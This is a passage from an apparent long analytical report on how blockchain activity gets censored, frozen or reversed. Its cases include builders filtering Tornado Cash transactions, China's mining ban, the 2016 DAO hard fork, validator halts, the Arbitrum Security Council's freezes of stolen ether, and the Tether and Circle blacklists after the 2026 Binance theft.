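Even the small overall fall may not mean that fewer transactions got through. If three transactions that would have gone into three builders' blocks all wait for Titan, they may end up in one block. The number of blocks with Tornado Cash transactions then falls by two-thirds, but the number of transactions stays the same. *Expanding Mempool Perspectives*, a 2025 analysis, describes small builders that collected the mixer's transactions in this way.

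Brownworth and colleagues attribute the builders' change of course to greater clarity about the law. The timing fits, but US prosecutors charged two of Tornado Cash's founders in the same month. Builders who had ignored a civil dispute over the Treasury's powers might have paid more attention to an indictment. Weekly data can't separate the effects of two events so close together.

### How much depended on Titan

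Brownworth and colleagues call the position of Tornado Cash's users precarious because it depended on one builder, Titan. The dependence was real, but its practical effect was modest. Titan built 10.6 percent of blocks, so if it alone had included the transactions, the average wait would have been a little over nine blocks, or just under two minutes.

Tornado Cash transactions could also get in without Titan, through validators who build their own blocks. The study of large builders did not cover these validators, who produce about 8 to 10 percent of all blocks. According to *Expanding Mempool Perspectives*, they included the second-largest number of Tornado Cash transactions in the year before the paper appeared. They use standard software that sorts transactions by tip, and few are likely to rewrite it to filter transactions. If Titan had stopped including Tornado Cash transactions and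 all of these validators had continued, the average wait would have been two to two and a half minutes.

The market has changed since then. On the day in August 2026 that MEV Watch recorded, Titan built 54 percent of the blocks that came through relays, Quasar 19 percent and BuilderNet 13 percent. A transaction that only Titan accepted would now get in after about two blocks. Titan would also be the obvious builder to approach first for a government that wanted to slow a contract, but the government would still have to deal with the other builders and with validators who build their own blocks.

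### Did the holdouts act on principle?

Brownworth and colleagues infer philosophical motives from the lower priority fees of blocks with Tornado Cash transactions. Two of them repeated the argument in Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), which puts the gap at 15 to 23 percent.

Their regression results imply a slightly wider range. They compared 2.6 million blocks in four ways, and dividing each estimated difference by the average fee of a block without the mixer's transactions gives these gaps:

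| What the comparison adjusts for | Difference in ether | Average of other blocks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0202 | 0.0876 | 23% |
| The builder | 0.0104 | 0.0875 | 12% |
| The month | 0.0195 | 0.0876 | 22% |
| Both | 0.0124 | 0.0875 | 14% |

The gap shrinks by nearly half when blocks are compared only with others from the same builder. Much of it therefore reflects which builders included the transactions, rather than what they gave up by including them. In the unadjusted comparison, whether a block contained a Tornado Cash transaction accounted for only about 0.003 percent of the variation in fees.

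More importantly, the comparison can't show whether including the transactions cost anything, because that depends on what the same block would have earned without them. Blocks could hold up to 30 million units of computation at the time, and Heimbach and colleagues found that blocks from builders used slightly more than half of that on average. Most blocks had room left, so an extra transaction usually added its tip without displacing another. A builder who cared only about money would have included it, however low the block's other fees were.

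A profit motive could even produce the gap. Builders bid against each other for each block, and those with the most lucrative private transactions tend to win when there is a lot to earn. When there is little to earn, a small builder that includes Tornado Cash transactions can bid slightly more than a rival that refuses them. *Expanding Mempool Perspectives* argues that some small builders won auctions this way. If so, blocks with the mixer's transactions would have low total fees because they won when fees were low.

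The fee comparison also counts only priority fees and leaves out what users pay builders directly. Heimbach and colleagues' averages imply that these direct payments made up about a third of what users paid block producers in the first months.

The strongest evidence against the philosophical reading is that in August 2023 some builders stopped including the transactions within two weeks of a court ruling. Those builders had probably not been acting on principle before it. They may have been waiting to see whether anyone would enforce the sanctions, or doubted that the sanctions applied to them. Wahrstätter and colleagues point out that reasons for filtering are just as mixed. An operator facing an unclear law may filter to reduce legal risk, to avoid helping criminals or to look responsible to investors.

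Titan's behavior is harder to explain. It may have believed in open access, considered itself outside US jurisdiction, or wanted the tips that its competitors had given up.

Validators' motives are no clearer. The two largest validators in the study proposed about 40 percent of all blocks and kept proposing ones with Tornado Cash transactions, while some others never did. Liberty Street Economics notes that validators' records hardly changed even when builders' did, and takes this as a sign that large validators value resistance to censorship. But a validator connected to neutral relays includes such transactions simply by accepting the highest bid, without making any decision about sanctions. After August 2023, Titan built nearly all the blocks with Tornado Cash transactions that the two largest validators proposed, so these validators could have behaved as before while builders decided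 whether to include the transactions.

Boss and Bodó trained programs to predict which blocks would contain sanctioned transactions. The relay, the builder and the time the block was produced were among the most useful predictors, while profit from ordering transactions was of little use. This supports the view that each producer's policy mattered more than profit. However, the most precise version of their program found only 29 percent of the blocks that contained sanctioned transactions.

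Boss and Bodó also suggest that users may have paid more to get sanctioned transactions through, citing a roughly tenfold rise in the "gas" these transactions carried after a listing. Gas measures how much computation a transaction needs, and its price is separate. Checking a mixer's proof takes far more computation than a simple payment, so a change in the types of transactions could produce that rise without anyone paying extra for inclusion.

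### China tells its miners to leave

In June 2021, China's government banned Bitcoin mining altogether rather than asking miners to filter transactions. China had long hosted more of Bitcoin's computing power than any other country, but its share had been shrinking for some time before the ban, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus*.

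Miners are easier for a state to find than validators. A mine is a building full of machines that use a lot of electricity, so the local power company knows where it is. China's mining ban cut Bitcoin's total computing power by more than a third within weeks.

The network slowed down but kept running. Bitcoin's software automatically adjusts the difficulty of the miners' puzzle to keep blocks about ten minutes apart, however many miners have left. It does this every 2,016 blocks, which normally takes two weeks. If 40 percent of the computing power disappears, blocks take nearly 17 minutes on average until the next adjustment, which brings the average back to ten.

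The adjustment also means that miners who stay earn more. The total payment for each block stays the same, so when 40 percent of the computing power leaves, everyone else's share rises by two-thirds. That gives miners abroad a good reason to buy the idle machines and run them. Rauchs (2021), who led the Cambridge research on digital assets, reported that by the end of August 2021 the United States had the largest share of computing power, followed by Kazakhstan and Russia. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining new data reveal a surprising resurgence* reported that total computing power had reached a new record by April 2022.

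The same release showed that mining had resumed in China. Cambridge's figures put the country's share at zero after the ban but at 21 percent by January 2022, a rise the researchers attributed to covert operations. Cryptonewz's *China's Global Bitcoin Hashrate Share Leaps up from Zero to Over 21%* quotes their warning that miners could hide their location with virtual private networks. The zero was therefore probably never accurate, and some miners who seemed to leave and return may have stayed in China throughout.

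More recent estimates come from Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026). The two sets of figures may not be fully comparable, but they show how far mining has moved:

| Country | January 2022, Cambridge | Third quarter of 2026, Hashrate Index |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| China | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| Kazakhstan | 13.2% | 2.4% or less |
| Canada | 6.5% | 2.6% |
| Russia | 4.7% | 17.2% |

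China ranks third in the world in Bitcoin mining, five years after banning it. Bitcoinist's *China's Bitcoin Hashrate Jumps To 14%, Securing 3rd Place Globally* put the country's share of global hashrate at 14 percent in late 2025 and attributed mining's return to cheap electricity and spare data-centre capacity. Canaan, which makes mining machines, had also seen more demand from Chinese customers. Hashrate Index put China's share at 12.0 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

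Miners in China probably make more guesses per second at the puzzle now than they did before the ban. Hashrate Index attributes about 115 exahashes per second to the country, where an exahash is a billion billion guesses. Before the ban, the entire network ran at less than 200 exahashes per second, and China's share had fallen below half. Newer machines make more guesses for the same electricity, so China doesn't necessarily have more mines or use more electricity for mining than in 2021.

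### Two governments, two kinds of pressure

The US Treasury and the Chinese government put pressure on different people for different purposes. The Treasury wanted to cut off only one service on Ethereum. Its pressure eventually led most large builders to filter transactions, even though it had not addressed an order to any of them, but the transactions they refused took only a minute or two longer to be included. China wanted mining out of its territory. It removed a large part of the network within weeks, and its share in the 2026 figures is still far below the level before the ban, so the policy partly worked by its own standard.

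In both cases, people outside the state's reach could collect the income that those inside gave up. Foreign miners earned the block rewards that Chinese miners left behind, and Titan earned the tips that other builders refused. Block rewards could pay for new mines in Texas or Kazakhstan. Tips from a few hundred mixer transactions a week would barely matter to a large builder, but including those transactions cost almost nothing, so even small tips were enough incentive.

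China also gave up a stronger form of control when it expelled its miners. For years, it hosted more than half of Bitcoin's computing power, so in theory it could have imposed a blacklist worldwide by ordering its miners to reject any block containing a banned transaction. It would have needed the cooperation of the mining pools, whose operators choose the transactions for thousands of individual miners, and miners could have responded by switching to foreign pools or moving abroad. No country now hosts a majority of the computing power. The United States has the largest share, at 37 percent, and would need Russia or several smaller countries to join it to reach a majority.

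## The DAO fork of 2016: stopping a contract by changing the chain

In July 2016, when Ethereum was less than a year old, a large majority of its miners acted together against one contract, although no government had asked them to. They switched to software that moved about 12 million ether out of an investment fund called The DAO and its offshoots so that investors could reclaim it.

### The fund and its flaw

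The DAO's founders wanted a venture capital fund without managers. Investors sent ether to a smart contract in exchange for DAO tokens and would vote on which projects to finance. A company called Slock.it wrote the code. *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on "The DAO"* (Mark, Zamfir and Sirer, 2016) reports that by 26 May 2016 the fund had raised 11.5 million ether in three weeks, worth $150 million and equal to 16 percent of all ether. Ethereum Classic's *Genesis*, a partisan history by supporters of the chain that rejected the fork, puts the share at 14 percent. The fund's terms stated that the code overrode any description of it.

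Investors could not simply withdraw their money. They had to split off a "child DAO", a new fund with the same code, and move their share into it. Daian (2016), in *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, traced the theft to the order of steps in the function that did this. Suppose an attacker has a stake of 100 ether and asks to split:

1. The function looks up her balance and calculates that she is due 100 ether.
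2. It sends 100 ether to her child DAO.
3. It pays out any reward she has earned by calling an address she controls.
4. It sets her balance to zero.

The address in step 3 can belong to another contract, which runs its own code when the call arrives. The attacker writes that code to call the split function again. Step 4 hasn't happened yet, so her recorded balance is still 100 and another 100 ether leaves the fund. If she does this 20 times before letting any of the calls finish, she collects 2,000 ether on a stake of 100. Programmers call this a reentrancy flaw. In *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again*, Sirer (2026) compares it to a cash machine that hands over the money before deducting it from the account.

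The flaw was already known. Daian notes that the fund's programmers had fixed it in the same function, in a code update that The DAO had not yet adopted. According to CIO's *A blockchain 'smart contract' could cost investors millions*, Slock.it's founder wrote on 12 June that the problem put no DAO funds at risk.

Five days later an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth between $50 million and $60 million, or nearly a third of the fund. Volunteers then used the same flaw to drain the rest into their own child DAOs before anyone else could. BitMEX's *Revisiting "The DAO"* lists people from Slock.it and the Ethereum Foundation among the volunteers. They secured about 70 percent of the money without changing the chain.

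### Why there was time to respond

The attacker could not spend the ether straight away. Nobody could withdraw money from a new child DAO during the 27 days it took to form, as Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's creators, announced in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) on the day of the attack. A history in the AI Incident Database puts the full exit process at 48 days or more: seven to vote on the split, 27 for the child DAO to form, and 14 to approve a payment from it. The attacker had completed only the vote, so the earliest date for a payment was 28 July. But from mid-July the attacker could begin splitting the money into further child DAOs, which would have made it harder to trace.

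The delay kept the stolen ether in accounts that everybody could identify. If the attacker had been able to sell it within the hour, a reversal would have taken it from the buyers, who would have opposed the fork. The delay also gave developers, who lived in several countries, almost five weeks to argue about what to do, write the software and persuade miners to install it.

### The soft fork and why it failed

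Buterin's announcement included a proposal for a soft fork. Miners would treat any transaction that reduced the balance of The DAO or its child DAOs as invalid, and would reject any block containing one. This stronger form of exclusion would have trapped the money without reversing any past transaction.

The developers left the decision to miners. Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, explained how the vote would work in Geth, the Ethereum Foundation's main software for running a node. Miners in favour of the freeze would lower the gas limit, which caps the computation in each block and then stood at 4.7 million. If the limit was at or below 4 million at block 1,800,000, due around 30 June, every miner with the new software would enforce the freeze, including those who had voted against it. Miners who did not update counted as opposed. The freeze would also have trapped the funds of investors who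 had left The DAO honestly, but a later release exempted them.

Most miners worked through pools, whose operators chose the software. dr_pra (2016) announced in *DAO soft fork voting on Ethpool & Ethermine* that the two pools' votes needed no minimum turnout. Partway through the vote, miners with 19 percent of Ethpool's computing power had voted for the soft fork, those with 6 percent had voted against, and those with the other 75 percent had not voted. The pool then used all its computing power to support the soft fork.

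On 28 June, two days before the deadline, the blog Hacking Distributed (2016) described a way to paralyse any miner who enforced the freeze. Someone would send a transaction that performed a million calculations and only then called the attacker's child DAO. Normally the sender pays for the computation even if the transaction fails. But miners enforcing the freeze could not include this one in a block, so they would do the work and collect no fee. The sender could offer an enormous fee, knowing she would never pay it, so that miners' software picked her transaction first. A stream of such transactions could have left Ethereum with mostly empty blocks.

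Miners couldn't solve this by searching transactions for the child DAO's address, because a program can disguise the address or compute it while running. In general, the only sure way to learn what a program will do is to run it.

Lange (2016) confirmed the flaw for the Ethereum Foundation the same day in *Security Alert* and rated its severity high. He suggested that miners vote against the soft fork until somebody found a better solution, and pointed out that nobody could retrieve the money before 14 July anyway. Miners reversed their votes within hours, and the developers withdrew the release.

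A week later, Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) argued that the same attack would defeat any majority's attempt to exclude transactions based on what they do. That now seems too strong, since Ethereum's largest builders excluded Tornado Cash transactions for months in 2023. Specialist builders already test many transactions they don't use, so a few more wasted runs probably add little to their workload. The original blog post had also suggested partial defences, such as refusing further transactions from any address that sent one of these. So the attack increases the computing power needed to exclude transactions, but a builder with enough to spare can still do it.

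### What the hard fork changed

The remaining choices were to do nothing or to change the ledger directly. Hacking Distributed estimated that investors would lose 30 to 100 percent of their money without a fork. Ethereum Classic's history disputes this, arguing that the volunteers could have followed the attacker into every new child DAO and blocked her until she gave up. They might have managed it, but only by acting in time at every round, and a permanent stalemate would still have left investors without the stolen third.

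Wilcke (2016) set out the plan in *To fork or not to fork*. The developers listed more than 100 accounts, comprising The DAO, its child DAOs and the side accounts attached to them. The new software contained a one-time instruction to move all the ether in these accounts to a recovery contract at the start of block 1,920,000. Every node running it changed the balances without any account holder signing a transaction. Nodes without the new software kept the old balances, so the two groups had different ledgers from then on.

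The fork did not change Ethereum's ordinary rules. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), the technical record of the fork, calls it an "irregular state change" and notes that transaction and block formats and the instructions available to programs stayed the same. The earlier blocks, including the record of the theft, also stayed in place, so the common description of the fork as a rollback is wrong.

The fork did not delete The DAO's program either. Investors handed their DAO tokens to the recovery contract and received 1 ether for every 100 tokens. The recovery contract looked up each investor's balance in The DAO's own contract, so the refunds worked only because that program kept running. Of the five kinds of halting, this was closest to a freeze, except that the money then went back to the investors. The developers could have used the same method to erase the code.

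The change took effect on 20 July. Investors had already recovered about 4.5 million ether when Buterin announced the result in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016). According to CoinDesk's *One Month After Ethereum Fork, Millions in DAO Funds Unclaimed*, 2.29 million ether, about a fifth of the total, was still unclaimed a month later.

### How much support did the fork have?

Geth's users could choose either version of the ledger, but most people keep their software's default settings. Wilcke announced that a "coin vote", with one vote per ether, would decide whether Geth would fork by default.

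The fork won 87.28 percent of the vote, according to *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019). The paper describes the voters as DAO token holders, but anyone with ether could vote. According to Ethereum Classic, the votes cast represented only 6 percent of all ether, so those in favour represented about 5 percent. Ethereum Classic also reports that the vote opened and closed within 12 hours and that a quarter of the votes came from one address.

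The large address did not decide the result. Even if it voted for the fork, about 83 percent of the remaining votes were in favour. The low turnout and short notice are more serious objections, because people with money in The DAO had the most reason to follow the news and vote in time. Fortune (2016) reported the complaint that influential supporters of the fork had invested in The DAO. All 11 of the fund's curators, who could veto some of its decisions, had worked for the Ethereum project or its foundation.

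Miners gave the fork much broader support. Buterin put the share mining on the new chain at roughly 85 percent. But a miner whose chain loses earns coins that may be worthless, so he has to guess what other miners will do, whatever he thinks of the fork. His choice is therefore not necessarily better evidence of consent than a vote, even though mining costs money. When Ethpool polled its miners on the hard fork, 65 percent of the voting power was opposed. The pool backed the fork anyway because the other large pools were doing so and it did not want to risk its miners' income. The 85 percent therefore includes people who disagreed with the fork, as well as people who had updated Geth and kept its default setting.

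On 26 July the Ethereum Foundation committed its staff and money to the new chain. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) cited the coin vote and the number of applications and services that had moved. The new chain kept the name Ethereum.

### The chain that kept the old ledger

A few miners carried on with the old ledger, which became known as Ethereum Classic. Its supporters wrote in a "declaration of independence" that they were continuing a blockchain free from censorship and third-party interference. Everyone who held ether before the fork now had the same amount on both chains.

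Poloniex, a cryptocurrency exchange, listed the old chain's coins within days of the fork, which gave miners a way to earn money from the chain. It might have been abandoned if the coins had stayed unsaleable. According to Ethereum Classic's history, representatives of the Ethereum Foundation had repeatedly assured Poloniex that the community had little or no interest in the old chain. Other exchanges followed, and by early September the coins were worth $119 million in total, according to Fortune. A government that wanted to enforce a fork would therefore have good reason to pressure exchanges as well as miners.

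After the volunteers stopped blocking the attacker on the old chain, she took about 3.5 million of its coins. They were worth around $5 million at the September price, roughly a tenth of the value of the original theft. Volunteers also held investors' coins on the old chain and sent about 4 million of them to exchanges to sell, without asking the investors. The exchanges froze most of these coins, and investors could later claim them through a withdrawal contract.

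The split also harmed people who had never invested in The DAO. A payment signed for one chain was also valid on the other, so anyone could copy it to the other chain, and some users lost coins this way. The developers had not built in protection against this, perhaps because that would have meant admitting that the old chain might survive.

Ethereum Classic still runs, but Sirer puts its market value at far less than 1 percent of Ethereum's. Gabriel Shapiro, a cryptocurrency lawyer, told The Block in *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* that Ethereum's response had brought its community together, which is a fair description of those who stayed with Ethereum.

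### Could a state have ordered it?

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments, published the first official US findings on The DAO on 25 July 2017, a year after the fork. The SEC (2017) concluded that DAO tokens were securities, so anyone selling such tokens had to register the sale or qualify for an exemption. It brought no charges, but the report warned people who might sell tokens in future. By then The DAO had no money left to freeze.

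In 2016 a court could perhaps have ordered the few developers who maintained Geth to publish a version that moved the money, but it could not have made thousands of miners, exchanges and users around the world install it. They installed it voluntarily, and several circumstances made that likely. The DAO held about a seventh of all ether, so many of the people who ran or used Ethereum had money in it. Others worried about what a thief with 5 percent of the currency might do to the network. Ethereum was worth only about $1.5 billion, and few businesses yet depended on a ledger that nobody would alter. Many users also trusted the small group of developers who proposed the change.

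A government can't easily create these conditions. When the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, the mixer's pools held deposits that their owners wanted left alone. A fork against the mixer would have refunded nobody, so Ethereum's users had no financial reason to support one.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) cites The DAO as evidence that halting even one rogue contract takes a contested fork of the whole network. The volunteers' rescue is a partial exception, since they emptied most of the fund by exploiting a flaw in the contract. Police with enough skill and speed could have done the same. To stop another contract this way, they would need to find a flaw in it, and a well-written contract may not have one.

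### The Parity wallets: a rescue refused

A second large loss came 16 months after the fork. Parity Technologies, co-founded by Gavin Wood, one of Ethereum's creators, had published a wallet that let several people control ether jointly. To save fees, the wallets shared one contract that contained most of their code. In November 2017 a user took control of that contract, apparently by accident, and triggered its self-destruct function. The wallets still held their ether but no longer had the code to send it.

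In April 2018 Afri Schoedon, who worked for Parity, proposed a hard fork to restore the missing code. In one respect this was a milder change than the DAO fork, because it would not have moved any balances. Ether holders still voted against it, Parity said it did not intend to split the chain, and the money is still frozen.

| | The DAO, 2016 | Parity wallets, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Ether at stake | About 12 million | About 514,000 |
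| Share of all ether | 14 to 16% | About 0.5% |
| Value at the time | About $150 million | About $150 million |
| Could a thief still take it? | Yes, within weeks | No |
| Coin vote | 87% for a fork | 39% for, 55% against |

The two losses were about the same size in dollars, but the Parity loss affected a far smaller share of Ethereum's users. Much of the frozen ether belonged to a foundation that Wood had helped to set up, so opponents could describe the proposal as a favour to insiders. There was also no deadline forcing a decision before the debate had finished, and by 2018 it was well known that a disputed fork could leave two chains behind. With only two cases, we can't tell which of these differences mattered most, but the Parity case shows that a technically easy rescue can still fail for lack of support.

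Attitudes had hardened further by about 2019, when Buterin asked his social media followers how much ether would have to be at stake for them to support another fork like the one in 2016. The Defiant reported that 63 percent of almost 14,600 respondents said intervention is never acceptable, but suggested that people might answer differently if the money were real. The vote on Parity's 514,000 ether involved real money, but most voters had none of their own in the frozen wallets. Ethereum has not faced another loss on the scale of The DAO, so nobody knows how its users would respond if a seventh of all ether were at risk again.

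## Later freezes and reversals: validators, upgrade keys and token issuers

Ethereum has not reversed a theft since 2016, but several younger networks have stopped their own chains or taken money back from thieves. These networks usually had far fewer people to persuade. Companies that issue tokens and small groups that hold upgrade keys have also frozen stolen money, sometimes in under an hour.

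### Chains with few validators

In October 2022 an attacker used a forged proof to make BNB Chain's token bridge pay out 2 million BNB, worth about $570 million. Fortune (2022) reported that Binance's chief executive announced his side had asked all validators to suspend the chain. Only 26 validators were active at the time, and BNB Chain (2022) said its team contacted them one by one across several time zones. Nansen's *BNB Chain’s Cross-Chain Bridge Exploit Explained* (2022) found that more than $100 million had reached other chains before the validators stopped the network.

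BNB Smart Chain restarted the next morning with an update that froze the attacker's accounts, according to Cryptonewz's *BNB Smart Chain Resumes Operations After $100M Exploit* (2022). BNB Chain also promised a vote on whether to freeze the stolen money, although the update had already frozen it.

While the chain was down, none of its contracts could run. A halt therefore stops even code that nobody can edit, but it also stops every other program and payment on the network, so validators are unlikely to maintain one for long.

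On 22 May 2025 a thief took $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs as smart contracts on Sui, another proof-of-stake chain. Jakobson reports in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* that validators froze only the thief's two addresses, refusing all transactions from them and trapping $162 million. A transaction on Sui takes effect only after validators with two-thirds of the stake approve it, so validators with slightly more than a third can block it permanently. On Ethereum, one willing block producer can include a transaction unless a majority rejects the block.

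Returning the money required a software change. The Sui Foundation, which supports the network, organised a vote among validators, weighted by stake. The proposal needed more yes than no votes, and validators with over half of the stake had to vote yes or no. It passed within two days, with 90.9 percent of the stake in favour. The upgrade let another address act as each of the thief's addresses for a single transaction, whose contents the developers fixed in advance. The money went to a wallet with six keys, any four of which could release it. Cetus, the foundation and the auditor OtterSec held two keys each.

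The foundation left its own stake out of the vote to stay neutral, but it had an interest in the result because Cetus's repayment plan also relied on a loan from the foundation. Opponents could not easily keep the old ledger running the way Ethereum Classic's supporters did in 2016, because under Sui's rules validators with less than a tenth of the stake cannot approve transactions.

Berachain's validators halted the entire network in November 2025 while the core team prepared a hard fork to recover users' money (The Block, *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork*, 2025). A flaw in the exchange software Balancer had cost users of Balancer and related projects about $128 million on several networks. The validators had the new software a day later, but the chain stayed down until the companies that connect apps to it had upgraded too (The Block, *Berachain distributes hard fork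 binary to address Balancer V2 exploit*, 2025). Berachain recovered $12.8 million with the help of a friendly hacker (Miller, *Berachain Foundation Recovers $12.8 Million After Security Exploit*, 2025).

### Oasis: a court order that reached a contract

In all three cases the network's own community decided to act, but in February 2023 an English court ordered a company to act.

A year earlier, a thief had taken 120,000 ether, worth about $320 million, from Wormhole, another bridge. The trading firm Jump Crypto, which backed Wormhole, replaced the money. By early 2023 the thief was using much of the stolen ether as collateral for loans from Maker, a lending service built from smart contracts on Ethereum. He managed his loan accounts, called vaults, through Oasis, a website with its own contracts. He had also turned on an Oasis service that automatically buys or sells collateral when its price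 reaches a set level, which required him to give an Oasis contract permission to control his vaults.

Oasis could replace that contract. There were twelve upgrade keys, and any four of them were enough. On 16 February friendly hackers showed Oasis that the key holders could use this power to take a customer's collateral, which Oasis said it had not known. Five days later the High Court of England and Wales ordered Oasis to take all necessary steps to retrieve the assets. Analysts at Blockworks pieced together from the ledger what happened next:

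1. The key holders added an outside address to their group. Oasis described its owner only as a third party authorised by the court.
2. The enlarged group replaced the automation contracts with new versions.
3. The new versions used the thief's own permission to move his collateral and debts into a vault that the third party controlled.
4. The key holders removed the outside address from their group.

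After paying off the thief's loans, the new owner had about $140 million left. Blockworks concluded that the new owner was Jump Crypto, though Oasis did not name the party that had gone to court.

The court needed only a few people at Oasis, whom it could punish for disobeying, to carry out its order. They could do so without changing Ethereum or Maker or identifying the thief. But the order worked only because the thief had made the mistake of using Maker through Oasis and turning on its automation, which gave Oasis a permission it could use against him.

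### Arbitrum's Security Council

A DAO governs Arbitrum, an Ethereum Layer 2 network, but in an emergency, nine of the twelve members of its Security Council can change the network's core contracts immediately.

On 18 April 2026 a thief took tokens worth $292 million from KelpDAO, an Ethereum investment service. The thief used them as collateral to borrow ether from the lender Aave, according to BeInCrypto's *Arbitrum Security Council Blocks KelpDAO Hacker From 30,766 ETH*. About two days later, Arbitrum's Security Council froze 30,766 ether on the network, worth $71 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026).

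Arbitrum had no function for freezing an address, so its Security Council moved the thief's ether to a holding address instead, according to *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council's notice to the DAO. The council replaced the "inbox" contract on Ethereum, which passes messages to Arbitrum, with a version that could send a message in anybody's name. It then sent a message in the thief's name to transfer the ether and restored the original contract. This all happened in one indivisible step, so nobody else could use the new function.

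Most of the replies on Arbitrum's forum supported the rescue, but several people pointed out that the council could use the same method against any address and had published no rules for when it may do so. One commenter assumed that the authorities had requested the freeze, and another complained that the council had not disclosed whether the authorities were involved.

Three groups of Americans with no connection to KelpDAO also claimed the frozen ether. They had won judgments against North Korea worth about $877 million before interest, and argued that the thieves worked for that government. One of their lawyers posted a notice on the forum that forbade the DAO to move the ether, on pain of contempt of court (*[Constitutional] AIP*, Gerstein). ForkLog reported that the court papers classified the DAO as a general partnership, in which each partner can be liable for the business's debts.

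The DAO's members voted 90.96 percent in favor of releasing the ether to a fund for the theft's victims, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* reports that a federal judge in New York then allowed the formal vote and the transfer, but ruled that the restraint would still apply to the money once it reached its recipient, a company called Aave LLC.

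After the freeze, these creditors only had to serve papers on an organisation that controlled the money, whereas before they would have had to find the thief and take his keys. Freezing assets on a blockchain can therefore give courts a new power, regardless of who freezes them or why.

The council used the method again in October 2026, after thieves took about $6.36 billion from Binance on ten blockchains. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) called it the largest crypto theft on record. This time the council acted about four hours after the theft began. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) put the amount frozen at 8,425 ether and nearly 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's own token, together worth about $30 million.

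Returning the money takes longer. Binance asked the DAO to return it a week later and expected the process to take about 49 days, according to 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). It offered the council's members unlimited cover against legal claims and promised to wait if a court blocked the transfer.

Arbitrum is typical of Layer 2 networks. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) reports that the monitoring site L2BEAT found 79 of 83 give users no time to withdraw before an upgrade takes effect. Even an immutable contract on such a network may therefore depend on a few holders of the network's upgrade keys.

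### Tokens with a blacklist

The two largest dollar stablecoins, Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC, are smart contracts that record how many tokens each address owns. Each contract also contains a blacklist, which only the issuer can edit. Both contracts reject transfers from a blacklisted address, and USDC also rejects transfers to one. Every node applies these rules as part of the token's code, so the issuer needs no help from validators.

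Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue new ones to the victim. It has returned about $1.2 billion this way, according to Basis Desk. Circle's contract has no such function.

An issuer can also blacklist a smart contract. When the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, Circle blacklisted the listed addresses and froze about 75,000 USDC, including tokens in the mixer's pools. The pools' code was immutable and kept running, but it could no longer pay out USDC because Circle controls the separate contract that handles transfers of the token. Depositors lost access to their USDC, even if they had done nothing wrong. Tether did not freeze the addresses at the time and said no US authority had asked it to. In December 2023 it announced it would freeze wallets on the US sanctions list.

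The Binance theft was a much larger test. Tether froze 971 million USDT 37 minutes after the main wave of transfers, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Tether's total later passed 1.5 billion, according to Chowdhary's *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (2026). The thieves still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion, which no issuer can freeze.

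| Freeze | Who had to agree | Time since the theft | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether, October 2026 | One company | 37 minutes | $971 million at first |
| Circle, October 2026 | One company | 40 minutes | $823 million |
| Arbitrum, October 2026 | 9 of 12 council members | 4 hours | About $30 million |
| Arbitrum, April 2026 | 9 of 12 council members | About 2 days | $71 million |
| Oasis, February 2023 | 4 of 12 key holders, under a court order | A year | About $140 million |

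Fewer decision-makers generally meant a faster freeze, but preparation mattered too. Arbitrum's council needed nine signatures both times but acted more than ten times faster once it had a working method. Oasis needed only four signatures but took the longest, because for most of that year nobody knew the power existed.

Elliptic calculated that 44 percent of the money stolen from Binance had been caught by early November, compared with about 3 percent after the theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Most of that difference probably comes from what the thieves took. The Bybit thieves stole almost only ether and tokens backed by it, so Tether and Circle had very little to freeze. The Binance thieves also took billions in stablecoins.

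Courts acted after the companies did. Binance reported that $2.54 billion was frozen on the day of the theft, according to AsiaOne's *Binance says $3.2b in assets frozen as it probes security incident* (2026), whose headline uses Singapore dollars. By 1 December the total, including recovered money, was $2.86 billion, so almost nine-tenths of it dates from the first day. EconoTimes' *U.S. Court Authorizes Seizure or Restraint of More Than $1.2 Billion* (2026) reported that a US court gave this authorisation in mid-November.

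A court in Abu Dhabi ordered 18 companies, including Circle, to keep the stolen tokens frozen, according to Unchained's *Abu Dhabi Ruling Gives Binance a Legal Path to Reclaim Billions* (2026). The court could decide who owned the tokens only because private companies had already frozen them. On 1 December it approved a six-week deadline for handing them over, according to Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026).

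Freezing wallets quickly also leads to mistakes. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) reports that some of the wallets the issuers froze after the Binance theft did not belong to the hackers.

Before this, Tether had frozen far more than Circle. AMLBot, a compliance company, counted about $3.3 billion frozen by Tether and $109 million by Circle from 2023 to 2025. In February 2026, Tether said it had frozen $4.2 billion since its launch. If both issuers' Binance freezes stand, Tether's total is now at least $5.7 billion, and Circle froze over seven times as much in one night as in the previous three years.

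### How many chains can freeze an address?

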